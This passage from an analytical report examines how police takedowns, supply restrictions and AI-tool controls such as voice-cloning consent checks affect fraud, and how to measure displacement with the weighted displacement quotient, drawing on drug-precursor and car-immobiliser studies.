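In February 2025 Thailand cut off power, fuel and internet connections to scam compounds just across its border with Myanmar, and local militias released about 7,000 people. In October the Myanmar army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and SpaceX disabled more than 2,500 Starlink satellite terminals in the area. That month American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds. They also sought to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

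Freeing captives is a good enough reason for a raid even if the fraud continues elsewhere. The effect of raids on fraud is much less clear. Counts of released workers and seized coins don't measure how many calls stopped. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime warned in April 2025 that scam groups were responding to pressure by moving to more remote areas and other continents. Losses Americans reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, though they might have risen more without the raids.

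Confiscation on this scale may matter more than the raids. It takes money a group would need to rebuild, and it also affects the people in charge. By contrast, closing the laundering market Huione mainly sent its customers to a rival.

### When to pursue people and when to block the act

Enforcement suits distributed misuse best when a few people or suppliers are responsible for most of it. The NIJ reports that 2–5% of offenders commit half or more of all crimes. If 5% commit half, each of them commits on average 19 times as many crimes as each of the other offenders, so arresting one of them could prevent as much crime as arresting 19 of the others.

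It is difficult to choose which offenders to pursue. The NIJ adds that researchers have tried and failed to predict which young people will become heavy offenders. Suppliers are easier to pick out because they have to advertise. About three-quarters of booters publish how many attacks they have carried out, and researchers working with the police used these totals to rank the booters every week. The concentration of posts that Sundriyal and colleagues found on the Dread forum is a weaker guide, because people who write a lot about fraud may not commit much of it.

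Even a dominant supplier may be out of reach if it operates from a country that won't arrest or extradite its owners. Offenders can also move their equipment to places where police can't seize it. Of the booter domains seized in December 2022, 88% were registered in the United States, compared with 69% of those seized five months later. The samples are small, but the drop suggests that some operators had learned to avoid American companies. In such cases it may work better to seize money when it passes through a cooperative country, or to bring a civil case, as Microsoft did against sellers of stolen AI access.

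Quick replacement is a more common problem. A takedown that lasts six weeks may still be worthwhile if it costs little, or if the police time it for a period when many people would otherwise become victims. To achieve more, the police have to remove something that takes longer to rebuild than a website, such as LockBit's customers' trust or a scam group's savings.

AI weakens this approach when offenders no longer need a supplier. A booter's customer depends on somebody else's servers, but someone who runs an open-weight model and a voice-cloning program at home has no subscription for the police to cancel and no customer list for them to seize. The model's developer may not have broken any law. Arresting the user stops one offender but doesn't prevent others from running their own copies.

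Someone who uses AI for voice fraud still needs a phone line and a way to receive money. Police who want to reduce voice fraud should therefore spend more effort on phone companies that knowingly carry scam calls and people who recruit money mules than on sellers of AI tools. The exception is a seller that many offenders depend on.

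## Checking whether a control worked or moved the harm

If the authorities shut down a phone company that carries scam calls, complaints about that company will stop. The scammers may have given up, or they may be calling through another company. To find out which, someone has to count fraud in the places where the scammers could have gone.

### Where the harm can go

Suppose that a voice-cloning service starts to demand proof of the speaker's consent. Displacement could bring the fraud back in at least five ways:

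| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool | The caller downloads an open-weight cloning program |
| Method | The caller poses as a prosecutor, whose voice the victim has never heard |
| Target | The caller tries company accountants instead of parents |
| Place | The caller moves to a country where services ask for no proof |
| Offender | The caller quits, and somebody else starts calling the same people |

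A measure can also unexpectedly reduce crimes it did not target. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd say this happens because offenders are unsure how far the added risk extends and exaggerate how much less rewarding the crime has become. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglaries on the whole estate, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

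Offenders can find out in minutes whether an AI model will refuse a request, so one model's refusal is unlikely to keep them from trying others for long. They can't easily find out which providers keep records that could identify them, so if one service makes its outputs traceable, that may also deter people from misusing other services.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention. Many of these looked for more than one kind of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results:

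| What could change | Times checked | Displacement found | Spread of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Of the checks, 26% found any displacement, but that figure does not measure how much crime moved. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement to nearby places tended to be smaller than the original gain. Contrary to common belief, then, blocked offenders do not always go elsewhere.

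The review is less reassuring about AI because fewer than one in ten of its checks tested for a change of method, which is among the most likely responses to a restriction on an AI tool. An online offender can also switch to a foreign service without leaving home, whereas burglars tend to stay near places they know. The Center adds that people who offend for money are more likely to look for another way to earn it, and that some displacement goes unnoticed because offenders switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

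### Calculating how much moved

The criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson developed a simple measure of displacement, the weighted displacement quotient. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, applied it to housing estates in Milwaukee and Washington. It needs counts from three areas: A, where the control applies; B, where the harm might go; and C, a comparison area that the control should not affect. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the formula is:

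quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The areas need not be geographical. A could be fraud that uses one cloning service, and B fraud that uses other tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm falls from 100 to 60 in A, rises from 100 to 110 in B and stays at 100 in C:

(1.10 − 1.00) ÷ (0.60 − 1.00) = 0.10 ÷ −0.40 = −0.25

Ten of the 40 units prevented in A came back in B, so a quarter of the gain was displaced. A quotient below −1 would mean that displacement outweighed the gain, and a positive quotient would mean that the benefits spread to B.

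The answer depends heavily on the comparison area. If harm in C had risen from 100 to 125, the same figures for A and B would give a quotient of about +0.23. Harm in B would have risen less than in C, which would suggest that the control helped in B too.

The quotient doesn't show how much harm the control prevented overall, because a control that prevented 4 units and displaced 1 would also score −0.25. Bowers and Johnson have a second formula for the total net effect, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends:

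net effect = (A₀ × C₁/C₀ − A₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁)

In the first example, this gives 40 − 10 = 30 units prevented.

Cahill stresses that the quotient is only descriptive, so it can't rule out chance. It is also meaningless when harm in A has barely changed, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. And it misses any harm that moves outside B, which is a serious problem when offenders can choose among hundreds of tools.

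### A restriction that wore off

In mid-1995 the US government cut off a major source of the chemicals needed to make methamphetamine, known as precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55%.

The price was back to normal within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and drug arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially even while the drug was scarce.

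Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the initial success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". The shortage didn't last, because producers found other sources. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes a pattern that began with a 1988 federal law, which regulated the chemicals in bulk powder but not in tablets. Later laws covered tablets but exempted blister packs. After each law, producers switched to whatever was still unregulated, and eventually to ordinary cold medicines.

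Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted the sale of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. That was worthwhile in itself, because the laboratories are dangerous and polluting. But the researchers found no change in methamphetamine consumption, probably because Mexican imports replaced the lost production.

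The effects of some precursor controls have lasted much longer. In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls and judged 14 effective, with effects lasting from months to seven years. The other 23 controls covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or failed because suppliers found new sources or routes.

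One of the longest-lasting controls restricted a substitute chemical. The United States had regulated potassium permanganate, which is used to make cocaine, since 1989. In 2006 it also regulated sodium permanganate, a direct substitute. The share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery by the end of an eight-year study. Other events may have contributed, since Giommoni and colleagues saw a high risk of outside influences in seven of the 26 studies.

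### A restriction that lasted

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its key. It prevents hot-wiring, which used to be a common way to steal cars. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998.

van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, studied thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the EU may have acted in response to a surge in thefts that would have subsided anyway. But manufacturers had made the device standard at different times, so the researchers could compare cars built before and after each change while allowing for the car's age, its model and the year of the theft.

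A 2013 working paper reports that engine immobilisers lowered the theft risk of protected cars by about 51%, while the risk for older cars without one rose by about 30% (the paper gives these as log differences of 72% and 26%). The estimate for older cars is imprecise, but it suggests that thieves turned to easier targets. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the overall reduction in car theft at 40% after allowing for this shift. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700.

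Protection stayed about the same for cars built up to ten years after the change. Thieves could steal the key or tow the car away, but apparently only a minority did. Thieves took about ten years to find a way to reprogram the electronics. The device protected cheap cars best, probably because joyriders gave up more easily than professionals who stole expensive cars to sell.

### Which of the two an AI restriction resembles

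The two cases differ mainly in the substitutes available. Drug producers could switch to another source that was just as good, and one new supplier could serve many of them. Car thieves could switch to older cars, but owners scrapped more of these every year. A thief who learned to steal keys also still needed a different key for each car.

An AI restriction resembles the precursor control when offenders can download a substitute for free. It is weaker in one respect, because old cars disappear, while the supply of substitutes grows as people keep copying published models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) gives another example of deletion having little effect. It found that 63% of the archived models that users of the forum 4chan shared for making fake nude images were still available, although they had disappeared from their original host at least once.

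A restriction on a new ability also loses its effect once an open-weight model has the same ability. The closest equivalent to an immobiliser is a safeguard on the victim's side that works whatever tool the offender uses, such as a delay on suspicious transfers at every bank. The offender has to overcome that delay again with each victim. Offenders can still turn to gift cards and cryptocurrency, as car thieves turned to older cars without immobilisers, but these payment methods are not being phased out as the older cars were.

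Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 shows how quickly people can respond to an AI restriction. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with others in Austria and France. Among developers affiliated with an organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Their total activity showed no clear change. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate productivity loss of only 8.7%, so the size of the disruption is uncertain.

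Both studies found more interest in VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Some developers may have worked without ChatGPT instead. These developers were honest users, but a scammer has at least as much reason to get around a ban.

A case involving actual misuse is harder to interpret. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how deepfake activity changed on three other forums. It estimated the activity expected without these events by using a weighted mix of other sexual content on the same forums, a method known as a synthetic control.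 Actual activity was higher than expected on all three, although on one the rise had begun before either event.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved and did not fall overall. The evidence that it moved is fairly good. To show that the total did not fall, they would also need to subtract the posts that MrDeepfakes lost, but their data cover only the other forums. They also cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the shutdown.

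### How to evaluate an AI control

Suppose that several voice-cloning services plan to introduce a consent check. An evaluation could follow these steps:

1. **Record the starting point.** The services and banks should collect at least six months of weekly figures on attempts, successful frauds and losses, dated by when the fraud happened. They should note which tool the offender used, where they can tell, and how many honest customers use the services.
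2. **List the likely substitutes.** For a consent check, these include open-weight cloning programs, services that have not joined, and scripts that need no cloned voice. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises choosing places where offenders have a reason to go. It also warns against making the displacement area too large, since a modest increase would then be hard to see.
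3. **Choose a comparison group.** It should follow the same general trend as the controlled group but be out of the offenders' reach. Fraud with other cloning tools would be a bad choice, because that is where offenders are likely to go. Similar fraud in a country where the services don't operate might work.
4. **Stagger the start.** If the services introduce the check in different countries at different times, countries that are still waiting can serve as a comparison, as the American states did for the medicine laws. Assigning individual accounts at random would work less well, because an offender could keep opening accounts until one had no check.
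5. **Set the review dates and the stopping rule** before anyone has seen the results.

Losses are what matter most, but they take a long time to show up. Other indicators change sooner:

| Indicator | When it is likely to change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time that offenders need to restore a service | Hours to weeks | Whether customers come back |
| Underground price of an account or tool | Days to months | Free substitutes, and advertised prices that nobody pays |
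| Share of attempts that use other tools | Weeks to months | Tools that investigators can't identify |
| Losses, by date of payment | Months to years | Victims who never report |

A temporary rise in the underground price suggests that the control caused a shortage that offenders have since overcome. But the benefits may outlast the price rise, as they did when methamphetamine's price returned to its earlier level more than a year before hospital admissions did. If the price never changes, the control may have restricted something that offenders didn't need, or they may have found a free substitute immediately.

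Reviews after six weeks, six months and 18 months would suit most AI controls. The effects of some police takedowns wore off within six weeks. By six months, an open-weight model may have caught up with the restricted one. By 18 months, most delayed reports should have arrived, though reports of some investment scams take longer. A control that still works at that point needs only occasional checks for new ways around it.

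The stopping rule should depend on the control's cost. If each unit of harm in the earlier example is valued at $10,000, the control prevents $400,000 of harm where it applies, and $100,000 of harm reappears elsewhere. If the control costs $180,000 in administration and lost legitimate use, its net benefit is $120,000. It would break even if $220,000 of harm reappeared, which is 55% of the harm prevented, or a quotient of −0.55. This is the same break-even switching share calculated for model restrictions, but measured here instead of assumed.

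The services could agree to end or redesign the check if the quotient is below −0.55 at both the six-month and 18-month reviews. They should also end it if fraud has not fallen where the check applies, in which case the quotient is no use. If the data are too uncertain to decide, they could reasonably keep a cheap check for longer but let an expensive one lapse.

### Results that mislead

Reported losses can rise while actual losses fall. Suppose a new right to reimbursement reduces the number of frauds from 1,000 to 800, but the share of victims who report them rises from 10% to 15%. Reports rise from 100 to 120, so the policy looks like a failure. A survey that asks a random sample of people the same questions before and after the policy begins would avoid most of this problem.

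The number of scams that reach people, and what those people lose, are better measures of harm than the number of attempts a company blocks. Companies often present blocked attempts as harm prevented, but that number can rise while more scams get through. If a filter stops 90% of 1,000 scam messages, it blocks 900 and 100 reach users. If the scammers then send 5,000, it blocks 4,500, but 500 reach users. Many of the blocked messages may also be repeated attempts to reach the same person.

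Governments and companies often introduce several controls at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones worked. Britain's reimbursement rule, for example, came alongside payment delays and better detection of mule accounts. If the danger is too urgent to introduce the controls one by one, different banks or regions can introduce them in different orders. If that is impossible, evaluators can still measure the effect of the whole package, but that result can't justify keeping every part of it.
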